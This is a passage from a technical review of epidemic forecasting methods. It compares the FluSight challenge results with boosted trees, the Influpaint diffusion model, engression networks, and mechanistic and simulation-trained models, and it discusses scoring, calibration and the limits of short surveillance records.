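| Version | Relative WIS | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Trees and autoregression combined | **0.618** | 96% |
| Flusion, with all three components | 0.622 | 96% |
| Trees alone | 0.625 | 95% |
| Trees trained separately for each state | 0.780 | 89% |
| Autoregression alone, hospital admissions only | 0.815 | 92% |
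| Trees, hospital admissions only | 0.857 | 84% |
| Baseline | 1.000 | 89% |

Nearly all of Flusion's success came from the main set of trees, which would have won the season alone. The trees beat the simpler autoregression when extra data gave them a longer record to train on. When they trained only on the short record of hospital admissions, as the autoregression did, they did worse than it and their intervals were too narrow.

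Ray and colleagues did not train the autoregression on the older records, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the lead over it came from the trees and how much from the additional data. An autoregression trained on three records might have narrowed the gap.

Ray and colleagues corrected the FluSurv-NET figures because they miss more patients in some years than in others, and the ILI figures because they include illness caused by other viruses. These corrections were unnecessary, since the trees did slightly better with the uncorrected figures, at 0.600.

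Flusion also failed during midseason dips, as the earlier example would suggest. In New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, admissions peaked around Christmas, fell and then rose to another peak in late February or early March. At the start of February, Flusion and the FluSight ensemble both forecast that the decline would continue. Flusion's intervals were otherwise slightly too wide, with 58% of outcomes inside the 50% intervals.

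Boosted trees had already done well in general forecasting competitions, including a series of real-time COVID-19 contests in 2020 on the data-science competition site Kaggle. Flusion's result shows that machine learning can win a flu challenge without a deep or generative network. However, the result covers only one season, and Ray and colleagues warn that a model trained on seasonal influenza might do less well in a pandemic.

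### The severe season of 2024–25

The next season was harder to forecast. Weekly admissions passed 50,000, about twice the peaks of the previous two years, and there were two peaks several weeks apart. Models trained on earlier seasons predicted that the decline would begin much earlier than it did. Delphi found this error in its own forecasts and in the best entries from other teams, and found that scores were about twice as bad around the peak as before or after it.

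PSI-PROF, another entry from Predictive Science, had the best average WIS that year, at 128.6 across all forecasts. CMU-TimeSeries scored 139.7 and the FluSight ensemble 140.8. CEPH-Rtrend had the lowest absolute error of the median.

The Carnegie Mellon entry is a useful benchmark because its main components are simple, and a large neural network would need to beat it to justify the extra effort. One component predicts admissions from the latest two weekly values and trains only on the same part of earlier seasons. Another adds emergency-department visits from the same two weeks.

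*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the FluSight ensemble with the baseline over three seasons. The ensemble's average WIS for states was about a quarter lower than the baseline's in 2022–23 and 2023–24, and 40% lower in 2024–25. Both scores worsened between the last two seasons, but the ensemble's lead grew because its score rose from 43 to 75 while the baseline's rose from 57 to 125. The baseline repeats last week's count, which works badly when admissions change quickly.

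Redman and Mullany (2026) entered a very different method that season, described in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. It fits a linear rule to recent data from all places together and runs the rule forward. It used no earlier seasons that could suggest a peak, so it projected that the early rise would continue, and for the first five weeks it beat both the baseline and CMU-TimeSeries. Then it kept forecasting growth when admissions were about to fall. Over the whole season, its state forecasts had an average WIS of 191, against 163 for the baseline and 109 for CMU-TimeSeries.

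Afterwards, Redman and Mullany found that capping every forecast at the highest count from the previous two seasons would have given the method a WIS of 142, beating the baseline. They don't recommend this as it stands, since the true peak was well above that cap. A retrospective study could have included the cap from the start and reported only the better score, which a real-time test prevents.

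### The 2025–26 entrants

No evaluation of the 2025–26 season seems to have appeared yet, but the list of entrants shows which methods teams used. In mid-February, CDC (2026) charted national forecasts from 33 models, including Flusion, CMU-TimeSeries, two versions of PSI-PROF and the diffusion model Influpaint.

Another entry, OHT_JHU-nbxd, appears to be a neural network from the research organization One Health Trust. On its *Respiratory Illness Forecasts* page, the organization describes a model that compresses past admissions and weather data with a convolutional network, then uses N-BEATS to produce a forecast. The organization trained the flu version on FluSurv-NET, laboratory and ILI data as well as the newer hospital counts. Flusion used nearly the same combination, so comparing their scores would help show whether a deep network can use these data better than decision trees can.

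### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts for the United States in a similar format in April 2020. According to Mathis and colleagues, its ensemble was the only model whose death forecasts beat the baseline in every location. From April 2020 to November 2021, though, the ensemble was only 1% more accurate than the best single model.

Forecasts of deaths were too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Deaths follow infections by weeks, so forecasters had more advance notice of changes in deaths than of changes in cases. Frutos and colleagues recall that the accuracy of individual case models varied from week to week. An ensemble that gave more weight to recently successful models therefore worked well for deaths and less well for cases.

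By 2024–25 the hub was forecasting hospital admissions, and fewer teams took part. Delphi reports that the ensemble came first with an average WIS of 35.2. The best individual entry was UMass-ar6_pooled, an autoregression fitted to all states together, which scored 37.8. CMU-TimeSeries, which had done well on influenza, scored 44.8.

### How far to trust the rankings

A different model won each of the four admissions seasons: an autoregression, a mechanistic model, boosted trees and another mechanistic model. With 53 places and about 30 weeks, a season contains thousands of forecasts, but they all concern the same epidemic, and a model that misjudges its peak will do so in many states at once. Delphi found that the spread of each model's scores in 2024–25 was larger than its average score, and it warns against drawing many conclusions from the averages.

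If some models were reliably better than others, giving them more weight should improve the ensemble. Frutos and colleagues tried this on three seasons. They gave each model a weight based on its relative WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks:

weight of model m = exp(−θ × rWISₘ) / Σ exp(−θ × rWIS)

The sum runs over all models, and θ controls how much more weight goes to models that have performed well recently. With θ = 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with 1.0. Frutos and colleagues chose θ using recent data and capped each weight at 0.3.

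For state forecasts, the best weighted version beat the unweighted ensemble by 13% in 2022–23, 6% in 2023–24 and 4% in 2024–25. A weighted median based on the previous two weeks did better than the unweighted ensemble in all three seasons. For national forecasts, however, a different version did best each season, and nobody could have known beforehand which it would be. In 2022–23, one weighted average did much worse, with a WIS 3.6 times that of the unweighted ensemble and well above the baseline's. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may still be the best option.

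The FluSight Network could learn its weights from seven seasons because its teams had run the same models on all of them. FluSight's current entries change too much from year to year for that, and they also change during a season. Delphi started 2024–25 with an average of a linear trend and typical values from past years. It changed how it combined them a week later, then added an autoregression in December and emergency-department data in January. These were sensible responses to a difficult season, but the score for CMU-TimeSeries reflects a team's decisions over six months more than any one algorithm. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast better, with a statistically significant link in four seasons. Practice probably helps, though teams that forecast badly may also be more likely to leave.

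Missing forecasts further complicate the comparison. Evaluators usually exclude models that submitted less than 75% of the possible forecasts, which removed 12 models in 2022–23 and left 16. In 2025–26, a model called UM-DeepOutbreak was missing from CDC's charts in mid-February, appeared among 36 models a week later, and was missing again from the 29 shown at the end of May. Such a model may never receive a season score, so the published rankings contain little information about methods that teams tried and abandoned.

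The same forecasts can rank differently depending on how they are scored. On raw counts, a mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins came last in 2022–23, with a relative WIS of 1.88. On the logarithms of the counts, its relative WIS was 0.82, which put it sixth of 18, counting the ensemble and the baseline. It probably made some very large errors in big states or busy weeks, and taking logarithms shrinks such errors.

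How scores are averaged can matter as much. FluSight reports the mean score over all forecasts, whereas AI4CastingHub, a Canadian challenge, reports the median. Redman and Mullany entered the same method in both in 2024–25. It overestimated the influenza peak in both countries, and a coding error also spoiled two weeks of its Canadian forecasts. It still beat the Canadian baseline and the only two other entries with enough forecasts to be scored, because a few very wrong forecasts hardly change a median. They affect the mean more, which makes the mean more useful to a hospital that plans its beds around the forecasts.

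## Diffusion models and networks trained on scoring rules

A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that changes during training. Diffusion models and engression networks are newer and also turn random noise into possible futures, but each is a single network trained on a fixed objective. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images of past epidemics, and an engression network learns to minimize a score for probabilistic forecasts.

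### A flu season as a picture

Influpaint, the diffusion model that Lemaitre and Lessler entered in FluSight, treats a US flu season as a grayscale picture. The picture has a column for each of 52 weeks and a row for each of the 50 states and Washington DC, and each pixel's brightness represents that week's hospital admissions in that place. The network trains on pictures of complete seasons, most of them simulated.

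Lemaitre and Lessler convert each count x to a brightness z:

z = 2√(x/M)

where M is the largest value in the dataset. If M were 10,000, a week with 2,500 admissions would have a brightness of 1. A week with 100 admissions would have a brightness of 0.2, compared with 0.02 on a linear scale, so small states remain visible next to large ones. The square root also made the forecasts more accurate. Image networks usually rely on neighboring pixels being related, but changing the order of the states did not affect Influpaint's performance.

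### Learning to remove noise

In each round of training, the computer takes a picture x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 500 at random, and adds noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

Here ε is a picture made of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A picture at step 10 still looks like a flu season, while one at step 500 is pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise that the computer added. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate, ε_θ:

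L = E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

Suppose a pixel's brightness is 1, its noise is −0.5 and ᾱₜ is 0.81. The noisy pixel is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.436 × (−0.5) = 0.68. The network has to recover the −0.5 from this value and those of the other 2,651 pixels, which it can do only if it has learned what flu seasons look like. If it predicts −0.3, the pixel adds 0.04 to the loss.

To generate a new season, the computer starts with pure noise and works backwards, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step:

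xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε_θ(xₜ, t)] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ × new noise

The schedule βₜ sets how much noise each training step adds, and σₜ sets how much new randomness each backward step adds. The last backward step adds none.

Minimizing squared error makes the network estimate an average of the possible outcomes, which does no harm here because the network removes the noise gradually. A network that made its forecast in a single step would just predict that average. In the earlier example, 200 and 800 admissions are equally likely after the midseason dip, and these outcomes can be rescaled to −1 and 1. If the noisy value is 0.5, the best estimate of the true outcome depends on how much noise remains.

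| ᾱₜ | Best estimate of admissions |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (almost all noise) | 515 |
| 0.5 | 683 |
| 0.9 (little noise) | 800 |

At the start, the estimate is close to the average of 500, so it hardly moves the sample toward either outcome. As the noise shrinks, the estimate moves to the nearer outcome and the sample follows. About half of the random starting points end at 200 and half at 800.

This training avoids the contest between two networks that destabilizes GANs. The computer generates the noise itself, so the right answer is known and does not change as the network improves. The loss also penalizes omissions, because a network that had learned nothing about seasons with two peaks would make large errors whenever one came up in training. A GAN's generator has no equivalent penalty, because its loss covers only the samples it produces. Lemaitre and Lessler found that versions of Influpaint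 with a lower training loss tended to forecast better, though not always.

A diffusion model's loss can only penalize the omission of seasons that are in the training set. A network that minimized it perfectly would generate only copies of the training pictures, so a diffusion model produces new seasons only because it does not fit its data perfectly. Influpaint's seasons include early and late peaks, single and double peaks, and mild seasons with scattered cases, and Lemaitre and Lessler describe them as new. They do not report the distance from each generated season to the most similar training picture, which would be a more direct check.

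Weekly admissions are also less correlated between states in the generated seasons than in recent real ones, with an average correlation between two states of 0.65 compared with 0.83. If the forecasts have the same weakness, errors in different states will cancel too much when added up, and the intervals for the national total will be too narrow.

### Filling in the future weeks

Influpaint trains without any notion of past and future. It makes a forecast by inpainting, a technique for restoring missing parts of photographs. The simplest version, RePaint, works as follows:

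1. Start with a picture of pure noise.
2. Overwrite the weeks already observed with the real counts, blurred by as much noise as the current step requires.
3. Remove one step of noise from the whole picture.
4. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The network removes noise from the picture as a whole, so the future weeks should fit the observed ones. But when Influpaint used RePaint in its first FluSight season, 2022–23, its forecasts did not join up properly with the latest observed weeks.

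Later versions use CoPaint, which adjusts the whole picture at each step, including the observed part, to bring the predicted season closer to the real counts. Like PredGAN, Influpaint brings in the history only after training, but it generates 512 futures instead of one, each from a different noise picture, and calculates FluSight's 23 quantiles from them. That takes 20 to 40 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

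Because the history comes in only at this stage, the same network can also fill other gaps, such as a state that has stopped reporting. When Lemaitre and Lessler hid all of North Carolina's or Illinois's data, the network reconstructed plausible curves from the other states. It did poorly on Florida's early 2023–24 season, when admissions were much higher there than in neighboring states.

Influpaint's forecasts can also include distinct futures. In those for December 2023 and January 2025, some of the 512 trajectories rose over three weeks and others fell. Forecasters need this range at a midseason dip, when Flusion and the FluSight ensemble had both projected a continued decline. But these few examples don't show whether Influpaint gave each future the right probability.

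### Past seasons and real time

Lemaitre and Lessler tested the finished network on two past seasons and reported how earlier versions did in real-time FluSight forecasting. The retrospective ranks are based on total WIS, and the real-time ranks are based on average WIS (which they call absolute WIS) and relative WIS.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, total WIS | 5th of 33 | 8th of 43 |
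| Retrospective, coverage of 50% and 90% intervals | 48% and 85% | 51% and 85% |
| Real time, absolute WIS | 24th of 27 | 1st of 36 |
| Real time, relative WIS | 20th of 27 | 11th of 36 |
| Real time, coverage of 50% and 90% intervals | 29% and 72% | 15% and 53% |

In the retrospective test, Influpaint's total WIS was 6% lower than the FluSight ensemble's in 2023–24 and 19% lower in 2024–25. But Influpaint received corrected counts for the weeks before each forecast, while the ensemble's members had only the counts available at the time. Corrected counts gave Delphi's model a 20% advantage. A similar advantage would be enough to explain Influpaint's lead in both seasons.

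Lemaitre and Lessler also seem to have chosen the final settings, such as 500 noise steps instead of 200, based on forecast scores for these same two seasons. The training pictures could also have improved the scores by giving the network indirect information about one of its test seasons. They include simulations that modeling teams produced for 2024–25, probably after fitting their models to data from 2023–24.

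Influpaint had none of these advantages in real time. In 2023–24, its relative WIS was 1.10, so it did worse than the baseline, a forecast that repeated last week's count. In 2024–25, it had the lowest average WIS (97.9) and the lowest average error of the median (128.3) among the 36 models. Its relative WIS of 0.71 was well below the baseline's, but ten models did better on that measure.

The coverage of Influpaint's 50% intervals moved in the opposite direction, falling from 36% in 2022–23 to 28.7% and then to 14.8% in the season when it came first. Its 90% intervals missed almost half of all outcomes, so a hospital that prepared for the top of that range would often have been underprepared.

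The finished network had much better coverage for the same season, but it differed from the submitted version and used corrected data. Influpaint treats the latest counts as final and does not forecast revisions. Lemaitre and Lessler could separate the effect of the changes to the network from that of the corrected data by running the finished network on the counts available each week, as Ray and colleagues did with Flusion.

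### How an overconfident model can come first

WIS penalizes overconfidence, but errors in the median often worsen the score more. Suppose the errors in a forecaster's medians are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 admissions, but its forecasts have a standard deviation of only 28. Its 50% intervals would contain 15% of outcomes, about the same as Influpaint's. The table compares this forecaster with two well-calibrated ones, using the CRPS, which WIS approximates.

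| Forecaster | Actual standard deviation of errors | Claimed standard deviation | Coverage of 50% intervals | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and calibrated | 100 | 100 | 50% | 56 |
| Accurate but overconfident | 100 | 28 | 15% | 67 |
| Less accurate but calibrated | 120 | 120 | 50% | 68 |

Severe overconfidence raises the score by 19%, slightly less than making the medians 20% less accurate does. Influpaint had the lowest median error in the ranking, which could offset the penalty for intervals that were much too narrow.

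Every forecast also counts equally toward coverage, whereas average WIS depends mostly on large states and weeks with high counts. A model could get a good average WIS by forecasting California and Texas well in January, even if its intervals had poor coverage in most small states.

The difference between 1st and 11th place is probably due instead to missing forecasts. If all models had forecast the same weeks and places, ranking them by average WIS or by its ratio to the baseline's average would give the same order. But Lemaitre and Lessler included every model that had submitted at least 70% of its forecasts. Suppose the average WIS is 50 in each of 20 quiet weeks and 250 in each of eight weeks around the peak, so the season's average is 107. A model that matches these scores but misses four of the peak weeks averages 83. Relative WIS largely corrects for such gaps.

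Lemaitre and Lessler don't say how many forecasts Influpaint missed. Delphi's evaluation of the same season ranked other models first on both average WIS and median error, so the ranking evidently depends on which forecasts and models an evaluator includes. The 11th place is probably the better guide to Influpaint's accuracy, and is still a respectable result for a network with no built-in model of transmission.

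### Adding noise before the network

Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen developed engression, a regression method that needs neither a discriminator nor hundreds of denoising steps. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (Pathak and Chakraborty, 2026) adapts it to disease counts from many regions.

An ordinary regression adds its noise η after the function g has made a prediction from the input X, while engression adds the noise first:

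Ordinary regression: Y = g(X) + η

Engression: Y = g(X + η)

Suppose g predicts 10 cases next week if this week's count is 20 or less, and adds three for every case above 20. The noise is either −4 or 4.

| This week's count | Next week, noise added after g | Next week, noise added before g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or 14 | 10 or 10 |
| 20 | 6 or 14 | 10 or 22 |
| 30 | 36 or 44 | 28 or 52 |

Adding the noise afterwards gives the same uncertainty at every level, while adding it first makes the uncertainty small when there is little epidemic activity and large when cases are growing. At 20, the forecasts then spread mainly upwards. If g is steep enough, they can also split into two groups.

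Pathak and Chakraborty built three networks of this kind, all with an LSTM. MVEN adds noise directly to the recent counts. GCEN first combines each region's counts with those of nearby regions in a graph network, then adds the noise. STEN does the same with a simpler layer based on the distances between regions. Each network turns a history and random numbers into one possible future, as the generator of a conditional GAN does, and differs from that generator mainly in how it is trained.

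### The energy score

For each history in the training data, the network generates M possible futures Ŷ₁ to Ŷ_M. The loss compares them with the real outcome Y and with one another:

L = (1/M) Σⱼ ‖Y − Ŷⱼ‖ − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σⱼ Σₖ ‖Ŷⱼ − Ŷₖ‖

This extends the sample formula for the CRPS from a single number to a whole sequence of weeks. The second term again gives credit for variety among the samples. (The general version raises each distance to a power between 0 and 2, but a power of 1 worked best here.)

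Pathak and Chakraborty used only two samples per history, which reduces the loss to

L = ½‖Y − Ŷ₁‖ + ½‖Y − Ŷ₂‖ − ½‖Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂‖

In the example of the dip, the losses are as follows.

| The two samples | If 200 occurs | If 800 occurs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 800 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| 500 and 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 and 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the second term, all three pairs would have an average loss of 300, so training would not favor varied output. The second term subtracts 300 from the loss of the mixed pair and nothing from the loss of identical pairs. Because the network draws its samples independently, even a correct network produces two identical values half the time. Its average loss is therefore 150, the same as its CRPS in the earlier example.

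Like the diffusion loss, the energy score is fixed in advance, so the network is not trained against a second network. But with either loss, if the record contains only one such dip, the loss is lowest for a network that always repeats what followed it.

### Results on six datasets

Pathak and Chakraborty compared their networks with 12 other models. Three were statistical: STARMA, which predicts each region's count from past values and errors in that region and its neighbors; GSTAR, a similar autoregression with separate coefficients for each region; and GpGp, a Gaussian process. The others included an LSTM, DeepAR, and DiffSTG, which is a diffusion model for networks of locations. The table gives the mean absolute error at the shortest forecast range for each dataset.

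| Dataset | Length | Regions | Forecast range | Better of STARMA and GSTAR | DiffSTG | Best engression network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Japan | 216 months | 47 | 6 months | 5.67 | 19.95 | **5.29** |
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 months | 31 | 6 months | **292** | 1,292 | 296 |
| Influenza-like illness, US | 328 weeks | 50 | 4 weeks | 110 | 268 | **78** |
| COVID-19, Belgium | 776 days | 11 | 30 days | 132 | 158 | **55** |
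| Dengue, Colombia | 835 weeks | 33 | 4 weeks | **7.99** | 24.05 | 8.24 |
| Chickenpox, Hungary | 522 weeks | 20 | 4 weeks | 20.9 | 25.0 | **20.5** |

The study has 17 tests, counting those at longer ranges. The best engression network had a lower error than both STARMA and GSTAR in 12 of them. Its advantage was 29–58% for Belgium and the United States but only 1–7% for Japan. The better of the two statistical models had a lower error than the network in both tests for China and all three for Colombia.

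An engression network had the best CRPS in 16 of the 17 tests, but the comparison is unfair to the statistical models. Pathak and Chakraborty treated STARMA and GSTAR as point forecasters, so the models' CRPS equals their absolute error. Both models contain a noise term that could have supplied a distribution. If their errors were normally distributed and their forecasts had the right spread, their CRPS would be 29% lower than their absolute error. In this best case for the statistical models, one of them would have beaten every engression network in ten of the 17 tests.

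DiffSTG's large errors are weak evidence about diffusion models in general. Its designers made it for traffic and air-quality data, which are far more plentiful than epidemic data. Pathak and Chakraborty ran it with the original settings but gave their own networks 100 rounds of tuning for each test. They also included no last-value or seasonal baseline. All the tests on a dataset end on the same day, so the shorter test periods fall within the longer ones, and the 17 tests amount to six separate episodes.

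The engression networks were also overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained between 22% and 90% of outcomes, depending on the network and the test. GCEN, which had the best average rank by CRPS, averaged 60%, compared with 83% for DeepAR. Pathak and Chakraborty call coverage misleading because very wide intervals can reach 100%. That is a good reason to distrust GpGp's intervals, which were extremely wide, but GCEN's were still overconfident because they missed 40% of outcomes on average.

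Pathak and Chakraborty prefer the interval score and conclude that their networks did better on it. Yet for 95% intervals, DeepAR had a better interval score than all three engression networks in at least nine of the 17 tests, including every test on tuberculosis. They acknowledge that their networks' intervals can be too narrow and suggest recalibrating them afterwards. They also say that the networks have trouble with extreme peaks, which hospitals most need to prepare for.

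### What happens without the second term

The study also trained the same networks on mean squared error, which penalizes differences between samples instead of rewarding them, and the trajectories collapsed towards their average. In the six-month test on Japanese tuberculosis, this version of GCEN had an absolute error of 6.47 and a CRPS of 6.11. The two scores would be equal if all the samples were identical, so the samples must have been nearly the same. The normal version had a larger gap, with an absolute error of 5.29 and a CRPS of 4.23.

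Across the six datasets, training GCEN on the energy score reduced its CRPS at the shortest range by 10–37%. Adding the noise early also helped. When Pathak and Chakraborty instead added it to the finished forecast but kept the energy score, the CRPS was higher on every dataset, and more than twice as high for dengue and COVID-19. The version without the energy score and the one with late noise both used the settings chosen for the normal GCEN, which probably exaggerates the differences somewhat.

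This experiment is direct evidence, from real disease data, that a generator's loss function can make its samples less varied. It also supports the earlier objection to GAN forecasters that add each sample's squared error to the generator's loss. However, the experiment does not show how often GANs collapse on such data, because its networks had no discriminator.

### Comparison with GANs

Neither study included a GAN, so neither shows that diffusion or engression forecasts epidemics better than a GAN would. Influpaint is the better-tested method, with three seasons of real-time forecasts on record, which no GAN seems to have.

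The main advantages of the newer methods therefore come from how they train. Both have a stable target, and both penalize a model for omitting an outcome that occurs in the training data. These properties help when the data contain several outcomes for similar histories. They don't help with outcomes that are missing from the data, and both methods produced intervals that were too narrow on new epidemics. A flexible network may overfit the recorded outcomes under any of these losses.

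Researchers could easily use GCEN to compare training on the energy score with training against a discriminator, since it is already a conditional generator. For a fair comparison, they could train it once each way with the same data, noise and amount of tuning, then compare the CRPS and coverage on later outbreaks. GCEN took less than three minutes to train and evaluate in each of the 17 tests, so they could repeat the comparison on many outbreaks and from many random starting points.

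## How scarce data limits learned forecasters

The record of past influenza seasons in the United States is very short for training a neural network. Lemaitre and Lessler gathered 20 real seasons for Influpaint, 13 from ILI surveillance and 7 from FluSurv-NET, the older hospital network.

The 20 seasons probably cover little more than 13 different winters, because both systems were running through the 2010s. FluSurv-NET also includes only selected hospitals, and Lemaitre and Lessler used population figures to extend its counts to all the states.

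### What 51 places are worth

Each season has 52 weeks of data for 51 places (the 50 states and Washington DC), so the 20 seasons contain 53,040 numbers. But influenza rises and falls in most states at about the same time. In 2023–24 and 2024–25, the average correlation between two states' weekly admissions was 0.833.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose n series all have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

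σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent series, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The n correlated series are therefore worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the 51 places, the effective sample size n_eff is 51/(1 + 50 × 0.833), or about 1.2. More places would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.2 here. A second season unrelated to the first would double n_eff.

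The formula applies to estimating a mean when all pairs are equally correlated, but a forecaster has to learn other things, such as how admissions change after a particular run of weeks. The states' data probably contain more information about that. Much of the correlation comes from the winter cycle, which would make admissions in two states rise and fall together even if their epidemics had nothing else in common. Flusion's decision trees also forecast much better when they were trained on all states together than when separate trees were trained for each state. But extra states add little information about events they share, such as a severe strain or a second wave across most of the country.

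### Breaks in the record

The 20 seasons mix influenza-like illness (ILI) percentages with hospital admissions. Lemaitre and Lessler put the ILI seasons on a comparable scale using the peak sizes that other teams' simulations had projected, so the heights of the curves in most of Influpaint's "real" seasons depend partly on simulations.

Pandemics make some seasons unsuitable for training. When Ray and colleagues built Flusion, they left out 2008/09 and 2009/10 because of the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and 2020/21 and 2021/22 because there was little influenza during the COVID-19 pandemic. That makes sense for a model of seasonal influenza, but it leaves the model with no example of a pandemic to learn from.

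When FluSight switched from ILI to hospital admissions, the new target had almost no past data. Hospitals began reporting to the new system in 2020, before reporting was mandatory, and the first two years had very little influenza, so Flusion had only one ordinary season of admissions to train on.

Older records can also be hard to compare with newer ones. Ray and colleagues estimate that FluSurv-NET missed a larger share of patients in its early seasons than in later ones, so a rise in recorded patients can reflect better testing rather than a worse epidemic. Flusion's tree models still worked without a correction for this.

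### Why simpler models need less data

An autoregression can work with a short record because it has few coefficients to estimate. In a linear regression with p coefficients and n independent observations, errors in the estimated coefficients add about σ²p/n to the squared error of the forecasts, where σ² is the variance of the unavoidable noise. With 251 weeks of data, four coefficients add 1.6% of σ², while 100 coefficients add 40%. The larger model would need about 120 years of weekly data to reduce its added error to 1.6%.

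The simpler model can also be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. If b is the typical error that remains even with the best possible coefficients, the total added to the squared error is roughly

b² + σ²p/n

Suppose the four-coefficient model has the wrong structure, which adds 10% of σ² to its forecast error, and the 100-coefficient model has the right one. With 251 weeks of data, the simpler model's added error is still much smaller, at 12% of σ² against 40%. The larger model becomes more accurate only after 960 weeks, which is more than 18 years of data from a surveillance system that doesn't change.

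Counting a neural network's weights, as one would for a linear regression, exaggerates how much data it needs, because methods such as stopping the training early keep it from using all its weights freely. It still tends to need more data than simpler models. *SimbaML* (Kleissl, Drews and colleagues, 2023) compared several models on a simulated biochemical pathway, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 series. For small training sets, it recommends a random forest or a nearest-neighbor method, which forecasts from the most similar past cases. The neural network became a good choice only when there was plenty of data.

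*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasters on US records of 17 diseases, using the first 30% of each record for training and the rest for testing. ARIMA had an average squared error of 0.235 and the SIR model 0.427, both lower than the errors of seven neural and linear networks, which ranged from 0.450 to 1.575. ARIMA also had a lower absolute error than all seven networks, but SIR had a higher one than three of them.

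A mechanistic model has even more of its behavior fixed in advance. Awais, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A data augmentation strategy for deep neural networks*, fitted an SIR model to COVID-19 in Italy using only the 14 days before the lockdown of March 9, 2020. They had to estimate just two rates, β = 0.311 and γ = 0.033 per day, from which the equations can produce an entire epidemic, including its peak.

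That peak would have been badly wrong. The equations assume that people keep mixing as before, so with these rates infections begin to fall only after about 89% of the population has caught the virus. The first wave receded long before that. To fit the data after the lockdown, Awais and colleagues had to multiply β by a separate factor for each day. This added more than 100 numbers to the model, and a forecaster would not know the factor's future values.

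The 2020 review *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* notes that mechanistic models can forecast developments unlike any on record, but that those with many parameters may be more vulnerable to a wrong structure than flexible statistical models are. A very simple, partly mechanistic model gave the best forecasts of how chikungunya would emerge in the Americas.

Errors caused by a wrong model structure are easy to miss in simulations. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), the mechanistic model did better than the neural network on simulated epidemics, but the network had lower errors on real data from London. The simulated epidemics came from age-structured equations like those the forecasters assumed, whereas London's epidemic may not have followed them. The study suggests that the network's flexibility may have helped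 it there.

### Adding simulated seasons

One way to combine the two approaches is to train a flexible network on epidemics simulated by a mechanistic model. This gives the network plenty of examples, but it also learns any mistakes in the simulator. A GAN can produce extra examples too, but Kleissl and colleagues point out that generative networks themselves need large datasets, and a discriminator can memorize a small one. T-SIRGAN placed a GAN between the simulator and the forecaster, whereas the studies below use the simulations directly.

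Lemaitre and Lessler trained Influpaint on four mixtures of real and simulated seasons, keeping its other settings the same. The table gives the total WIS of its retrospective forecasts for 2023–24 and 2024–25.

| Training data | Different seasons | Total WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 1,260 | **647,816** |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 |
| Real only | 20 | 707,704 |
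| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 |

Training on the best mixture of real and simulated seasons gave a score 8.5% better than training on the real seasons alone. Yet the 20 real seasons were slightly more useful than 1,240 simulated ones, probably because the simulations are less varied than their number suggests. They come from at most a dozen models, each run many times under a few scenarios.

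The proportions also mattered. Both mixtures contain the same 1,260 seasons, and Lemaitre and Lessler repeated the real ones to reach the intended share. Each real season makes up 1.5% of the training examples in the better mixture and 3.5% in the other, where nearly all the benefit of the simulations disappears. The network may have begun to memorize the real seasons when it saw them that often.

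Each score comes from a single trained model, so some of these differences could be due to chance, especially the 2% gap between real and simulated data. Some of the simulations also date from after the first test season, which may have given the mixtures an unfair advantage.

Simpler ways of adding variety generally made the forecasts worse, and Influpaint worked best with none of them. Lemaitre and Lessler tried redrawing the counts with random noise, moving seasons by up to 4 or 15 weeks, and multiplying their size by a random factor, in one version between 0.1 and 1.9. Moving a mid-January peak 15 weeks later puts it at the end of April, so it isn't surprising that the network learned little about real influenza from such changes.

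### TDEFSI and unfamiliar seasons

Simulations should help most when the coming season is unlike any on record. In *TDEFSI*, Wang, Chen and Marathe (2020) provide some evidence for this from New Jersey and Virginia. They used EpiFast, which simulates individual people and their contacts, to generate 1,000 influenza seasons for each state. They drew on past surveillance data to choose realistic values for transmission and the number of early cases. They then trained an LSTM network on 800 of the simulated seasons and no real ones.

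The New Jersey network has about 336,000 weights, but each state's real training data cover only 251 weeks. The table shows the error (RMSE), in reported ILI cases, for four of the eight methods tested on 2016–17 and 2017–18.

| Method | New Jersey, 1 week ahead | New Jersey, 5 weeks ahead | Virginia, 1 week ahead | Virginia, 5 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 218 | 1,050 | **824** | 2,682 |
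| LSTM trained on real data | 240 | 1,070 | 1,083 | **2,438** |
| EpiFast fitted to real data | 238 | 871 | 1,300 | 4,284 |
| TDEFSI | **174** | **757** | 1,000 | 2,544 |

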